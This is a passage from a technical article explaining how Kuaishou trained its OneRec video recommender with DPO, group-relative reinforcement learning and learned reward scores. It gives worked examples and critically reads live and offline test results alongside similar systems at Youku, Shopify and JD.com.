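For a user with a given history, the loss on one pair is

DPO loss = −log σ( β × [ log( P_new(best) / P_old(best) ) − log( P_new(worst) / P_old(worst) ) ] )

- "Best" and "worst" are the sessions with the highest and lowest reward scores.
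- P_old is the probability that the generator gave a session at the start of the round. This copy stays fixed and serves as the reference.
- P_new is the probability that the generator in training gives the same session.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- β is a positive number that controls how far the new generator should move from the old one.

The formula follows from the goal of the older method, which was to maximise the expected reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from the reference. The best solution to that problem has a known form. For an output y with reward r(y),

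P_new(y) = P_old(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( P_new(y) / P_old(y) ) + β log Z.

Z is very hard to compute, but for a given user it is the same for every output, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard assumption about comparisons, gives the probability that someone prefers one output to another as σ of the difference between the outputs' rewards. The DPO loss is minus the logarithm of that probability.

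Suppose the reward model gives its highest score to a session of five gossip clips and its lowest to a session of five guitar lessons. The probabilities below are far larger than those of real 15-token lists, but only their ratios matter.

| Session | Reward score | P_old | P_new after some training | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip (best) | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
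| Guitar (worst) | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.5 | −0.69 |

At the start of the round, the new and old generators are identical, so both logs are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. After some training, the difference between the logs is 1.10. With β at 0.5, the loss falls to −log σ(0.55), or about 0.46. The generator was twice as likely to produce the guitar session as the gossip session, but now it is more likely to produce the gossip session.

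With β at 0.1, the same change would lower the loss only to 0.64, so the generator would have to move further from the reference to get the same reduction. Each pair's weight in the gradient also shrinks as the generator learns the preference. Rafailov and colleagues show that this weight is proportional to σ of the rejected output's implied reward minus the preferred one's, which falls from 0.50 to 0.37 with the original β.

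The loss depends only on how the two ratios compare. If the gossip session had fallen to 0.015 and the guitar session to 0.01, the loss would still be 0.46, even though both sessions would have become less likely. The lost probability could go to any other output, including poor ones. This is one reason to keep the next-token loss, which rewards the generator for reproducing real sessions.

DPO also doesn't use the size of the gap between the reward scores. Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 would have produced the same training as 0.80 and 0.30. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to make a separate reward model unnecessary, but Kuaishou needed one because it had no human comparisons. The "preferences" it trained on are therefore predictions of behaviour. If our user had asked for more guitar lessons, that request would have had no direct effect on the pair.

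The reference model is meant to keep the generator close to outputs that the reward model can score accurately. In OneRec, however, each round's generator becomes the reference model for the next round, so the DPO loss discourages large changes within a round, but small changes could still add up over many rounds.

### The live test

Kuaishou compared OneRec with its existing cascade on 1 percent of the traffic on the app's main page. The first two columns of figures below are the company's. The third comes from dividing total watch time by average watch time per video, which assumes that both measures cover the same views.

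| Version | Total watch time | Average view duration | Implied number of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion parameters, no preference tuning | +0.57% | +4.26% | −3.5% |
| 1 billion parameters, no preference tuning | +1.21% | +5.01% | −3.6% |
| 1 billion parameters, with preference tuning | +1.68% | +6.56% | −4.6% |

Most of the gain in watch time came from replacing the cascade with a large generator. Preference tuning added 0.47 percentage points, and making the model ten times larger added 0.64. The paper does not report the length of the test or margins of error. The extra 0.47 points are probably not due to chance, given how small a change was statistically significant in Kuaishou's later, larger trial.

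The benefit to users is less clear. On these figures, they watched fewer videos but spent longer on each on average. This could be because the videos suited them better and they skipped less, but a feed can also raise average view duration by choosing longer videos. The *OneRec Technical Report*, which Kuaishou published four months later, warns that longer viewing doesn't necessarily indicate good recommendations, because the number of videos viewed may fall significantly at the same time.

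Deng and colleagues also acknowledge that, watch time aside, their model has "limitations in interactive indicators, such as likes". They don't publish the live figures for likes, so we can't tell whether preference tuning narrowed or widened the shortfall. The problem continued in the next version. When its generator ran without an additional selection step, likes on the main app fell 2 percent.

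### Why the offline scores can't settle the matter

The paper's offline results look much stronger. The table shows predicted scores for sessions from the generator without preference tuning, with standard DPO, and with Kuaishou's iterative method.

| Version | Watch-time score, mean | Watch-time score, highest | Like score, mean | Like score, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | 0.0991 | 0.1529 | 0.0360 | 0.0660 |
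| Standard DPO | 0.1014 | 0.1595 | 0.0351 | 0.0644 |
| Iterative method | 0.1025 | 0.1933 | 0.0397 | 0.1203 |

The highest like score rose by 82 percent in the offline test, but likes were the weak point of the live system. The offline scores come from the pre-trained reward model, the same kind of model that chose the training pairs. Training therefore pushed the generator towards sessions that such a model rates highly, which is also what the test measured. A good result confirms that the training worked as intended, but it can't show that people liked the videos more.

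Looking at the highest scores makes this worse. When a model scores many candidates, it has often overrated the top one, because an error in a candidate's favour raises its rank. The mean scores are less affected, and they rose by only 3 percent for watch time and 10 percent for likes. The rise in the mean watch-time score is smaller than the spread the paper reports around each figure.

The live test deserves more weight than the offline table because its evidence comes from outside the reward model. However, it measured viewing, which is largely what the reward model was trained to predict. Deng and colleagues report no survey answers, although Kuaishou shows questionnaires to some of its viewers.

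### Pairs from self-play and real feedback

*Align³GR* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025), another Kuaishou project, relied less on predicted rewards. Its generator was tuned in two phases, first on pairs that compared its outputs with users' real choices, and then on users' reactions to its recommendations.

In the first phase, called self-play, the preferred output is the item the user chose next, and the rejected outputs are other items the generator produced. Training moves from easy comparisons to hard ones, and a comparison is harder when the two items' IDs share more initial tokens. In the four-product shop, if a customer's next purchase was the road shoes (A2), the frying pan (B1) would be an easy rejected item because its ID shares no token with theirs, while the trail shoes (A1) would be a hard one because they share the first token.

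The second phase sorts users' reactions into three levels: liked (such as a like or purchase), neutral (such as seeing an item without clicking) and disliked (such as pressing a dislike button). The generator first learns to prefer liked items to disliked ones, and then liked items to neutral ones. Unlike OneRec's rejected sessions, the disliked items reflect real users' dislike. The neutral labels are less reliable, since a person may scroll past an item when in a hurry.

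Each example has one preferred item and 20 rejected ones, so Ye and colleagues use the version of the loss that Chen and colleagues had developed for several rejected items:

loss = −log( exp(r_preferred) / [ exp(r_preferred) + sum of exp(r_rejected) ] )

Here each r is β log(P_new/P_old), as before. With one rejected item, this is the ordinary DPO loss. With 20 rejected items, the loss starts at log 21, about 3.04. Training pushes hardest against the rejected items whose probability has risen most relative to the reference model.

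Ye and colleagues tested each step on Amazon reviews of musical instruments. They measured how often the user's actual next item appeared among the model's top ten predictions.

| Preference tuning | True item in top ten |
|---|---|
| Basic version, 20 generated items rejected at random | 12.95% |
| Self-play, without ordering by difficulty | 13.56% |
| Self-play, easy to hard | 13.96% |
| Self-play, then feedback without ordering | 14.14% |
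| Self-play, then feedback from easy to hard | 14.42% |

The strongest rival system reached 12.24 percent. This test is better than OneRec's offline test because it checks predictions against what people did rather than against a reward model. But the "real-world feedback" was less direct than the name suggests, because a language model scored the sentiment of the reviews from 1 to 5 and the researchers treated those scores as likes and dislikes.

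In a live test on an advertising platform, the new system served 10 percent of traffic, or more than 40 million users, for several weeks. It raised revenue by 1.432 percent over a conventional retrieval model, compared with 0.555 percent for a TIGER-style generator. The system also had new semantic IDs and additional training tasks, so the whole gain can't be attributed to preference tuning. Revenue is the platform's measure of success, and it can rise because people see advertisements for things they want or because the system favours advertisements that pay more.

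### DPO at Youku and Shopify

Alibaba's video service Youku uses a loop much like OneRec's. In *SPAR* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a generator proposes videos by beam search, and a fixed ranking model trained on clicks and watch time scores them. The system then pairs each of several top-scoring videos with each of several bottom-scoring ones, rather than forming one pair per request.

Zhang and colleagues measured what this stage added when the rest of the system stayed the same. The generator's top prediction matched the user's actual next video 19.9 percent of the time before DPO and 20.8 percent after it. The next video was among the top ten predictions 48.3 percent of the time before and 49.5 percent after. The gain is modest, but it is again measured against people's behaviour rather than the scores that guided the training. The stage included continued ordinary training on recent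 clicks, so fresher data may explain part of the gain. In a seven-day live test, time spent per user rose by 3.95 percent, but that figure covers the whole redesigned system.

The e-commerce company Shopify found less benefit from DPO in product search. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (Kangaspunta, Hajji and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods. A language model scored how well products matched a query and the buyer's profile, and these scores guided the training. The relevance measure also uses a language model's grades, combined with signals of product quality such as ratings and sales. Purchase recall is the share of purchased products that appear among the first ten results.

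| Training | Judged relevance | Purchase recall |
|---|---|---|
| Before this stage | 0.2811 | 0.2840 |
| Imitating highly rated products | 0.2930 | 0.2767 |
| The same, plus DPO | 0.2937 | not reported |
| The same, plus DPO and generated candidates | 0.2950 | 0.2745 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.2970 | 0.2782 |

Imitating the products that the judge rated highly produced most of the improvement, and adding DPO on the same candidates barely changed the score. Purchase recall fell under every method for which the paper reports it. The company points out that this measure can't count a good product that buyers never saw, so the new results might have sold just as well. Still, the judge's scores rose while recall fell, and an evaluation that used only those scores would not have shown the drop.

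Another weakness of DPO is that its pairs go out of date. They come from an earlier version of the generator, so as training proceeds they may no longer contain the mistakes the current version makes. *MiniOneRec* (2025), an open-source system, warns that such training may stop improving too soon, and *TAGR* (2026), a system for live-stream advertising, lists stale feedback among the problems of existing methods. Kuaishou renewed its pairs in every round, but it trained on only two of the 128 sessions it scored. By June 2025, the company had replaced DPO with reinforcement learning, which can learn from the scores of a whole group of candidates.

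## June 2025: reinforcement learning with several rewards

Kuaishou replaced DPO with reinforcement learning. The generator produces recommendations, a reward model or a simple rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The *OneRec Technical Report* describes three rewards. A preference reward predicts how well a user will respond to a video. A format reward favours IDs that belong to real videos. The third reward serves the platform's needs, such as limiting content farms.

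In February, the generator recommended five videos at once, and the reward model scored them together. By June, the generator recommended one video at a time, as three tokens, and the preference reward depended only on the user and that video. A video therefore received the same reward whether or not the other videos in the list were similar to it.

Kuaishou trains this generator continuously on fresh data from the app, with two kinds of loss. For imitation, engineers discard the half of sessions with the shortest viewing time and apply the usual next-token loss to the rest, so viewing time affects the model before any reward does. For reinforcement learning, they randomly pick 1 percent of the users in that data. A separate server generates 512 videos for each of these users, and the reward model scores them. The server receives an updated copy of the generator every 1,000 training steps.

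### A learned preference score

Kuaishou's recommender has hundreds of goals from users, creators and the platform. Its engineers found that a formula with hand-set weights combined these goals inaccurately and ignored differences between users. They replaced it with the P-Score (preference score), a number between 0 and 1 that a neural network predicts for each user and video. The network has a separate branch for each type of reaction, such as clicks, long views and likes. A final layer combines what the branches have learned with information about the user and the video.

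The training loss for the P-Score is

loss = sum over actions x of wₓ × [ −yₓ log p − (1 − yₓ) log(1 − p) ]

Here p is the P-Score, yₓ is 1 if the user took action x and 0 if not, and wₓ is the weight of that action. A single score has to fit all the labels, so if someone watches a video to the end but doesn't like it, the long-view label pulls p towards 1 and the like label pulls it towards 0.

The business weights are still there, as weights in the loss. If a user takes action x with probability qₓ, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero shows that the best possible score is

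p = (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

This is the old weighted sum divided by the total weight. In the earlier example, the gossip clip had a 0.70 chance of a long view and a 0.05 chance of a like, and the guitar lesson had chances of 0.50 and 0.15. With equal weights, the ideal P-Scores are 0.375 for the gossip clip and 0.325 for the lesson. If likes count three times as much as long views, the scores are 0.21 and 0.24, and the lesson ranks first, as it did under the formula.

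Kuaishou's engineers call the P-Score personalised, and its predictions depend on the user, but the ideal score applies the same weights to everyone. The learned score can still rank videos better than the old system did, because the formulas used in practice are more convoluted than a weighted sum and lose information that the network keeps.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Pantheon*, describe how Kuaishou chose the weights when it first used this method, for live streams. Engineers had previously tuned the formula to maximise a target of their own making, such as twice the accuracy for clicks plus five times the accuracy for long views. The new procedure searches for weights automatically:

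1. Keep the best model so far as a benchmark, and train a second model with slightly different weights.
2. If the second model is more accurate on every objective, make it the new benchmark.
3. Otherwise, slightly raise the weight of the objective with the largest gap, and try again.

Accuracy here means how often a score ranks a stream the user acted on above one they didn't, averaged over users, so random guessing would give 50 percent.

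| Score used for ranking | Clicks | Likes | Follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate prediction for each action | 64.2% | 74.7% | 66.5% |
| Old formula | 61.2% | 68.3% | 57.6% |
| Learned score | 63.8% | 71.6% | 59.9% |

The learned score beat the formula on every objective. It was almost as accurate for clicks as a model that predicted only clicks, but it lost much more accuracy on follows, since no single ranking can suit every objective equally well. In live tests in four parts of the service, the number of users who clicked on a stream rose by 0.5 to 1.7 percent.

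Cao and colleagues aim for a Pareto optimum, a point at which no objective can improve without another getting worse. There are usually many such points, some favouring clicks and others follows. The search can therefore rule out wasteful choices of weights, but it can't determine how much a follow should be worth. The result depends on the search's starting point and the list of objectives. The seven main objectives in the tests were all clicks, views, likes or follows, so a user's wish to see fewer live streams would have had no direct influence.

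The learned score also kept nearly the same priorities as the old formula. It tracked long views inside a streaming room most closely, and likes and follows least. The engineers automated the tuning of this trade-off but didn't ask users whether it was the right one.

### Comparing each video with its group

Kuaishou adapted its training method from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a technique for language models. The generator writes a group of outputs for the same user, and training compares each output's reward r with those of the rest of the group:

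advantage A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and outputs with negative advantages less likely. Older methods trained an additional network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of training that network.

Suppose the generator writes four videos for one user. Their rewards have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.224.

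| Video | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +1.34 |
| 2 | 0.7 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −1.34 |

The first video gets three times as strong a push as the second. DPO would have used only the best and worst videos and ignored the size of the gap between them.

However, dividing by the standard deviation can magnify meaningless differences between rewards. Rewards of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 would produce the same four advantages, even if the reward model can't reliably tell such similar videos apart. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, a study at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that the reward model's errors dominate training when the rewards are close together. They add that GRPO works more cleanly in mathematics because a program can check whether an answer is correct, which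 isn't possible for a recommendation.

GRPO also limits how much each output can change the model. It uses the ratio

R = P_new / P_old

where P_old is the probability the generator gave a video when it wrote it, and P_new is the probability it gives the same video now. Training maximises the group's average of

min( R × A, clip(R, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function limits R to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a good video's ratio exceeds 1 + ε, making the video more likely brings no further benefit. Training also stops making a bad video less likely once its ratio falls below 1 − ε. But the penalty has no limit if a bad video has become more likely since the generator produced it.

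This can happen because the copy of the generator on the server lags behind the one in training, and because similar videos share tokens. In the four-product shop, training that favours the trail shoes (A1) also tends to make the road shoes (A2) more likely, even if the road shoes have a negative advantage.

Say a video with an advantage of −1.34 had a probability of 0.001 when the generator wrote it and now has a probability of 0.01. Its ratio is 10, so it changes the model ten times as strongly as it would at a ratio of 1. Such large updates can make training unstable. Kuaishou's variant, Early Clipped GRPO (ECPO), replaces P_old in the ratio with

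P′_old = max( P_new / (1 + ε + δ), P_old )

and treats the P_new in this expression as a constant when it computes the update. The ratio can then never exceed 1 + ε + δ. Kuaishou sets δ to 0.1. If ε is 0.2, the video's ratio falls from 10 to 1.3. Training still makes the video less likely, but with 13 percent of the force. The change doesn't affect good videos, since GRPO already ignores them above 1 + ε.

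The original method also penalises the model for moving too far from a reference model. Kuaishou dropped this penalty and relied on the next-token loss, applied at the same time, to keep the generator stable.

Kuaishou published no direct comparison of ECPO with the DPO training it replaced. The best available comparison comes from Shopify's product search, where Kangaspunta and colleagues found that GRPO scored 0.0021 higher on judged relevance than DPO with generated candidates. That is barely above 0.002, which they regard as the smallest difference that matters in practice.

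### Predicted viewing as the only reward

Kuaishou's engineers first used a single reward, the predicted chance that a user would view a video, to find good training settings. They compared each version's live results with the old recommender's. The last column below comes from dividing watch time by the number of videos viewed.

| Videos generated per request | Reinforcement learning | Watch time | Time in app | Videos viewed | Implied watch time per video |
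|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | No | +1.62% | −0.10% | −4.18% | +6% |
| 32 | Yes | +3.17% | +0.39% | −9.87% | +14% |
| 128 | No | +4.61% | +1.11% | −12.75% | +20% |
| 128 | Yes | +5.22% | +1.49% | −15.06% | +24% |
| 512 | No | +6.32% | +1.66% | −15.54% | +26% |
| 512 | Yes | +5.88% | +1.75% | −13.88% | +23% |

With 32 videos per request, reinforcement learning nearly doubled the gain in watch time, but users viewed almost 10 percent fewer videos than under the old system. Judged by total watch time alone, this would be a clear success. It might be worse for creators, whose work had fewer chances to be seen. It is unclear whether users benefited, as with the similar result in February's test.

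With 512 videos, by contrast, reinforcement learning slightly lowered watch time and recovered some of the lost views, while time in the app hardly changed. This is probably because the system picks the most promising of the videos it generates. Among 512, it can find videos with high predicted viewing even without reinforcement learning, so training adds less. Training raised the predicted-viewing score by 8 percent with 32 videos but by only 2 percent with 512, which supports this explanation.

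This also means that the reward itself, rather than reinforcement learning, was the main cause of the drop in views. An untrained generator with 512 candidates lost more views than a trained one with 32. The drop appeared whether the platform used the reward to train the generator or to choose among its outputs.

When the engineers generated training examples with beam search instead of random sampling, the gain in time in the app rose from 1.16 to 1.76 percent. With 128 outputs per request in the live system, increasing each training group from 128 to 512 videos raised the gain from 1.49 to 1.82 percent, but with 2,048 videos it was 1.78 percent. The engineers suspect that the generator's outputs weren't varied enough for a wider search to find better videos.

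### A higher score with little extra time in the app

Another experiment compared two sources of training videos. In one version, the original pre-trained model supplied them. In the other, the generator learned from its own current outputs, which in principle lets it keep improving beyond what the pre-trained model could produce.

| Source of training videos | Predicted-viewing score | Watch time | Time in app |
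|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 0.2262 | +5.35% | +1.51% |
| Current generator | 0.2389 | +6.19% | +1.56% |

The generator's score rose by 5.61 percent when it learned from its own outputs, but time spent in the app barely changed. Kuaishou's engineers blame a poorly defined reward, which they say led to "slight reward hacking". That is plausible, but people may instead have spent longer watching videos and less time on other things in the app, since watch time rose by about 0.8 percent while the number of videos viewed fell slightly. If so, the score partly tracked watch time, which was a poor measure of total time in the app.

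In experiments at JD.com, Xu and colleagues trained a generator with GRPO alone, using a live ranking model's predicted clicks as the reward. The average predicted-click score of the top ten products rose by 9 percent, but the product that the shopper chose next appeared among the top ten less often, in 10.4 percent of cases instead of 11.0 percent. Adding the next-token loss raised this rate to 11.1 percent and the predicted-click score to 21 percent above the starting point. In a live test, however, this version changed dwell time by 0.01 percent and the click rate by −0.09 percent, and neither change was statistically significant.

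The JD.com study also tested how reliable the ranking model was by using it to reorder a generator's lists. The generator produced 50 candidate products for each shopper and ordered them by its own probabilities. The shopper's real next choice was in position 15.8 on average, and reordering moved it only to 15.3. With 128 candidates, reordering made the average position slightly worse, from 35.6 to 35.9. The ranking model helped much more when the generator had placed the right product low on its list, but it did little or no good elsewhere, so the average barely changed.

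These results expose a weakness in Kuaishou's case for reinforcement learning, which was that imitation limits a generator to what the previous recommender showed. The reward model also learns from users' reactions to what that recommender showed, so it has the least data for scoring anything new the generator proposes.

Changing the reward helped with the drop in views. Kuaishou compared OneRec trained with the P-Score to OneRec without that reward. On the main app, watch time rose by 0.21 percent, time in the app by 0.26 percent and videos viewed by 0.17 percent. On Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app, the gains were 0.71, 0.22 and 0.35 percent. Users now watched for longer without viewing fewer videos. The engineers conclude that the overall experience improved, but all three figures measure how much people use the app. They would also rise if the feed had become more moreish, in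 Kleinberg and colleagues' sense.

### Why valid IDs fell below half

After Kuaishou added reinforcement learning with ECPO, more than half of the IDs the generator produced belonged to no real video, although it had previously learned to produce valid ones. Most possible IDs match no video, because even with codebooks of 8,192 entries, three tokens can form about 550 billion IDs, while the catalogue contains billions of videos.

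Kuaishou's engineers attribute the collapse to a "squeezing effect" that Ren and Sutherland (2024) used in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* to explain problems with DPO. A model's probabilities for the next token must add up to 1, so when training lowers one of them, the lost probability moves to other tokens. Ren and Sutherland show that most of it goes to the token that was already the most likely. Many other tokens can lose probability even though training did not penalise them.

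In one such training step, a generator has four possible next tokens. A standard formula called softmax turns the tokens' raw scores into probabilities. Penalising token 3 lowers its raw score by 0.9 in this example and raises each other token's raw score by its own current probability.

| Token | Leads to | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A real video | 0.60 | 0.725 |
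| 2 | A real video | 0.25 | 0.213 |
| 3 | A real video with a low reward | 0.10 | 0.027 |
| 4 | No video | 0.05 | 0.035 |

Token 1 becomes more likely, and token 2 slightly less likely. Token 3 leads to a real video, but it is now less likely than token 4, which doesn't. This matters because Kuaishou's system generates many candidates for each request rather than only the single best video, so its search has to go far down the list, where invalid IDs have become as likely as valid ones.

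The squeezing effect is strongest when training penalises an output that was already unlikely. GRPO trains on the generator's own outputs, so the effect should be milder than with DPO pairs from elsewhere. But a group of 512 videos includes quite unlikely ones, and roughly half the group may get a negative advantage. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found a similar side effect in language models, where penalising wrong answers under GRPO can leave the correct answers hardly more likely than before, or even less likely.

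At JD.com, the share of invalid IDs rose from 0.08 to 0.89 percent under GRPO alone, but only to 0.59 percent with the next-token loss added. Invalid IDs also became more common at Kuaishou, where the problem was much larger.

Kuaishou's format reward takes a few of the generated videos and gives each valid one an advantage of 1. It ignores the invalid ones, because penalising them would add more negative advantages and so more squeezing.

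The effect of the format reward depended on which videos it was used to check. In one experiment, engineers applied it to the five most probable of 128 candidates. Those five soon became 100 percent valid, but validity among all 128 rose for a while and then fell. The generator had learned to write valid IDs only among the candidates that were checked. When the engineers instead picked five candidates at random, validity across the whole set rose steadily to 95 percent. In live use, the format reward also increased time in the app by 0.13 percent and watch time by 0.30 percent.

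Platforms can also prevent invalid IDs by restricting generation to permitted items, but Kuaishou's approach has the advantage of repairing the generator's own probabilities.

### A cap on content farms

Kuaishou used its third reward to limit videos from content farms, which its generator had been showing more often than the old system did. Engineers choose a target share f for these videos. When the actual share exceeds f, the reward changes to

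r′ = α × r for a content-farm video, and r′ = r for any other video

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying the reward, instead of setting it to zero, means that a good content-farm video still scores higher than a bad one.

Suppose the first of the four videos in the earlier example comes from a content farm and α is 0.5. Its reward falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the group's mean falls to about 0.49.

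| Video | Old reward | New reward | Old advantage | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (content farm) | 0.9 | 0.45 | +1.34 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | +0.45 | +1.49 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.34 | −1.31 |

The generator now learns to show the first video less often, though that video still has the highest preference score for this user. The third video's reward hasn't changed, but its advantage is now slightly positive because its reward is higher relative to the others.

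The cap works only when a group includes some videos that don't come from content farms. If all four videos came from content farms, halving every reward would halve both the differences between the rewards and their standard deviation. The advantages would stay the same, and the generator would not learn to show fewer such videos. A group of 512 videos per user will usually include some alternatives, but the cap will be weakest for people whose candidates come almost entirely from content farms.

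In Kuaishou's experiment, this reward cut the exposure of content-farm videos by 9.59 percent, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable. Most of the content-farm exposure remained. Kuaishou doesn't publish the original share, but if 20 percent of videos shown had come from content farms, the new share would be about 18 percent.

Stable watch time suggests that users didn't miss the videos much. It can't show whether they preferred the replacements, and it is weak evidence about the effect on creators. If fewer content farms led people to make more original videos, both groups in the A/B test would eventually see those videos, just as both saw the angrier posts on Facebook.

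Kuaishou's engineers call f the "optimal proportion", but they don't say for whom it is optimal, how they chose it, or whether it applies to each user or to the app as a whole. The formula doesn't let users set their own limit, and someone who enjoys clipped television scenes gets the same α as someone who hates them. The reward also affects creators, because it depends on whether the platform labels them as a content farm, and a wrong label would reduce their audience.

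A platform has good reasons to make this choice. Mass-produced reposts can crowd out the people who made the original videos, and individual viewers have little reason to think about that when they scroll. But the company is deciding who gets an audience when it chooses the two numbers. It also uses its control to promote creators it considers good. According to DoNews' *快手技术副总裁占恺峤：算法赋能，让好内容被看见，让好创作获得回报* (2026), Kuaishou vice-president Zhan Kaiqiao said that technical upgrades, together with traffic reserved for "good" creators, had increased the audience of high-quality creators by 40 percent.

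### The generator still needs a scorer

Kuaishou tested two versions of the finished system against its old recommender. One version, the pure generator, showed users its most probable videos. In the other, the generator proposed candidates and the reward model chose which ones to show.

| Measure | Main app, generator alone | Main app, with selection | Lite, generator alone | Lite, with selection |
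|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.01% | +0.54% | +0.06% | +1.24% |
| Watch time | +0.07% | +1.98% | +0.05% | +3.28% |
| Videos viewed | +1.98% | +2.52% | +2.40% | +3.39% |
| Likes | −2.00% | +2.43% | −2.64% | +1.49% |
| Follows | −2.88% | +3.24% | −2.75% | +2.28% |
| Comments | −1.56% | +5.27% | −2.23% | +3.20% |

On its own, the generator matched the old system on time and views but got fewer likes, follows and comments. When the reward model selected from the generator's outputs, all three rose above the old system's levels. Selection would have made little difference if reinforcement learning had transferred everything the reward model had learned about users' reactions, so the generator evidently lacked much of that information.

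Matching the old system with a single model was still a considerable achievement, since engineers had refined the cascade for years. Kuaishou puts OneRec's operating costs at 10.6 percent of the cascade's. But the version that beat the old recommender still used a separate model to score candidates. Kuaishou settled on 512 candidates per request for live use. In its tests, increasing the number from 8 to 512 roughly quadrupled the P-Score, and increasing it further brought little benefit for the extra computation.

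The gains also depend on what OneRec replaced. At busy times, Kuaishou's old system saved computing power by showing leftover videos from earlier requests. OneRec took over only this cached traffic, about a quarter of requests, so part of its advantage came from responding to what users had just done. To measure that part, Kuaishou had the old recommender produce fresh results every time for another group of users.

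| Measure | Main app, against current system | Main app, against fresh results | Lite, against current system | Lite, against fresh results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.54% | +0.20% | +1.24% | +0.55% |
| Watch time | +1.98% | +0.75% | +3.28% | +1.58% |
| Likes | +2.43% | +0.88% | +1.49% | −1.71% |
| Saves | +2.93% | +0.73% | +1.91% | −1.03% |
| Comments | +5.27% | +3.18% | +3.20% | +0.60% |

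In this comparison, the gain in time in the app shrinks by more than half, and likes and saves on Lite fall instead of rising. OneRec still kept people in the app longer than fresh results from the old system did. Since OneRec handled only a quarter of requests, its effect on the lists it produced was probably larger than these averages suggest. But the claim that it improved every kind of interaction holds only against a system that served some results left over from earlier requests.

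Kuaishou nevertheless found the results good enough to expand OneRec. In its local services business, the value of sales rose 21 percent and the number of buyers rose 19 percent, and OneRec took over all requests there.

The combined system uses its reward model twice, to train the generator and to choose what users see. A video that the reward model overrates can therefore benefit at both stages, with no independent check in between. Kuaishou's engineers describe their reward design as "still very rudimentary" and list it among the main areas for future work.

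## August 2025 to July 2026: rewards that are harder to exploit

A reward model learns only from what the old recommender showed, so it is least reliable on anything new. In *OxygenREC-v2*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace reward hacking to this weakness.

Suppose a reward model scores 500 videos that a user would like equally, so a perfect model would give each one 0.50. Half resemble videos the old recommender often showed, and the model's typical error on those is 0.02. The other half resemble videos it rarely showed, and the typical error on those is 0.10. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of 250 scores is usually about 2.8 typical errors above the average. The top score is then about 0.56 among the familiar videos and 0.78 among the unfamiliar ones. Training pushes the generator towards the unfamiliar video, although the user wouldn't enjoy it more than the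 others. A wider search makes this worse because it finds larger errors.

### Rewarding what users did

The most direct way to make rewards harder to exploit is to reward only videos that people have watched. By August 2025 OneRec was handling a quarter of Kuaishou's requests, so the company had plenty of real reactions to the videos its generator chose. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how engineers turned these reactions into a reward. This also saved computing power, because generating and scoring extra candidates had required so much that the company could do it for only 1 percent of users, while the logs cover everyone.

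The engineers chose watch time because every view produces some and because it closely tracks time in the app, their most important measure. Raw watch time favours long videos, so they adjusted it for length:

1. Sort the user's past views into groups by video length. The groups widen as videos get longer, for example 16 to 32 seconds, then 32 to 64.
2. Find the share of past views in the same group that lasted no longer than the new one. This is the new view's rank, between 0 and 1.
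3. Give an advantage of +1 to the views whose ranks are in the top quarter of the training batch.
4. Give −1 to any video that drew explicit negative feedback, such as a press of the dislike button.
5. Ignore everything else.

Say a user watches 40 seconds of a gossip compilation and 24 seconds of a short guitar clip, and the top quarter of the batch starts at a rank of 0.8.

| Video | Length | Watched | Past views of similar length, in seconds | Rank | Advantage |
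|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip compilation | 100 s | 40 s | 5, 10, 20, 35, 40, 55, 60, 75, 90, 100 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Guitar clip | 25 s | 24 s | 3, 5, 8, 10, 12, 14, 18, 20, 24, 28 | 0.9 | +1 |

Raw watch time would have favoured the gossip. The rank favours the guitar clip, because this user rarely watches short videos for so long.

The rank compares each view only with that person's own habits, so even someone bored by the whole feed has views that rank near the top. A reward of +1 means that the person watched a video for longer than usual, but they may still not have found it worth their time. A video skipped after one second gets the same zero as one watched for an ordinary length of time, so only people who use the dislike button can push a video down.

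### Bounding the effect of a dislike

Real feedback made training less stable. ECPO, the method from June, limits each update based on the ratio of a video's current probability to its probability when the generator produced it. But the old cascade chose many of the logged videos and never computed such a probability. For those videos, Kuaishou's engineers set the old probability equal to the current one, so the ratio is always 1 and ECPO's limits never apply.

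At a ratio of 1, the gradient for a token with probability P contains the factor 1/P. This suits an unlikely video that the user enjoyed, because its probability can rise a lot. But a disliked video with a probability of 0.01 gets a factor of 100, even though its probability can hardly fall any further.

The engineers' new method, Gradient-Bounded Policy Optimization (GBPO), drops clipping and changes the number that each update divides by:

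- for a positive advantage, max( P_old, P_new )
- for a negative advantage, max( P_old, 1 − P_new )

As in ECPO, training treats the P_new in these expressions as a constant. The factor for a disliked video then never exceeds 1/(1 − P), which is the factor in the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions.

| Current probability of a disliked token | Factor at a ratio of 1 | Factor with GBPO |
|---|---|---|
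| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.01 |

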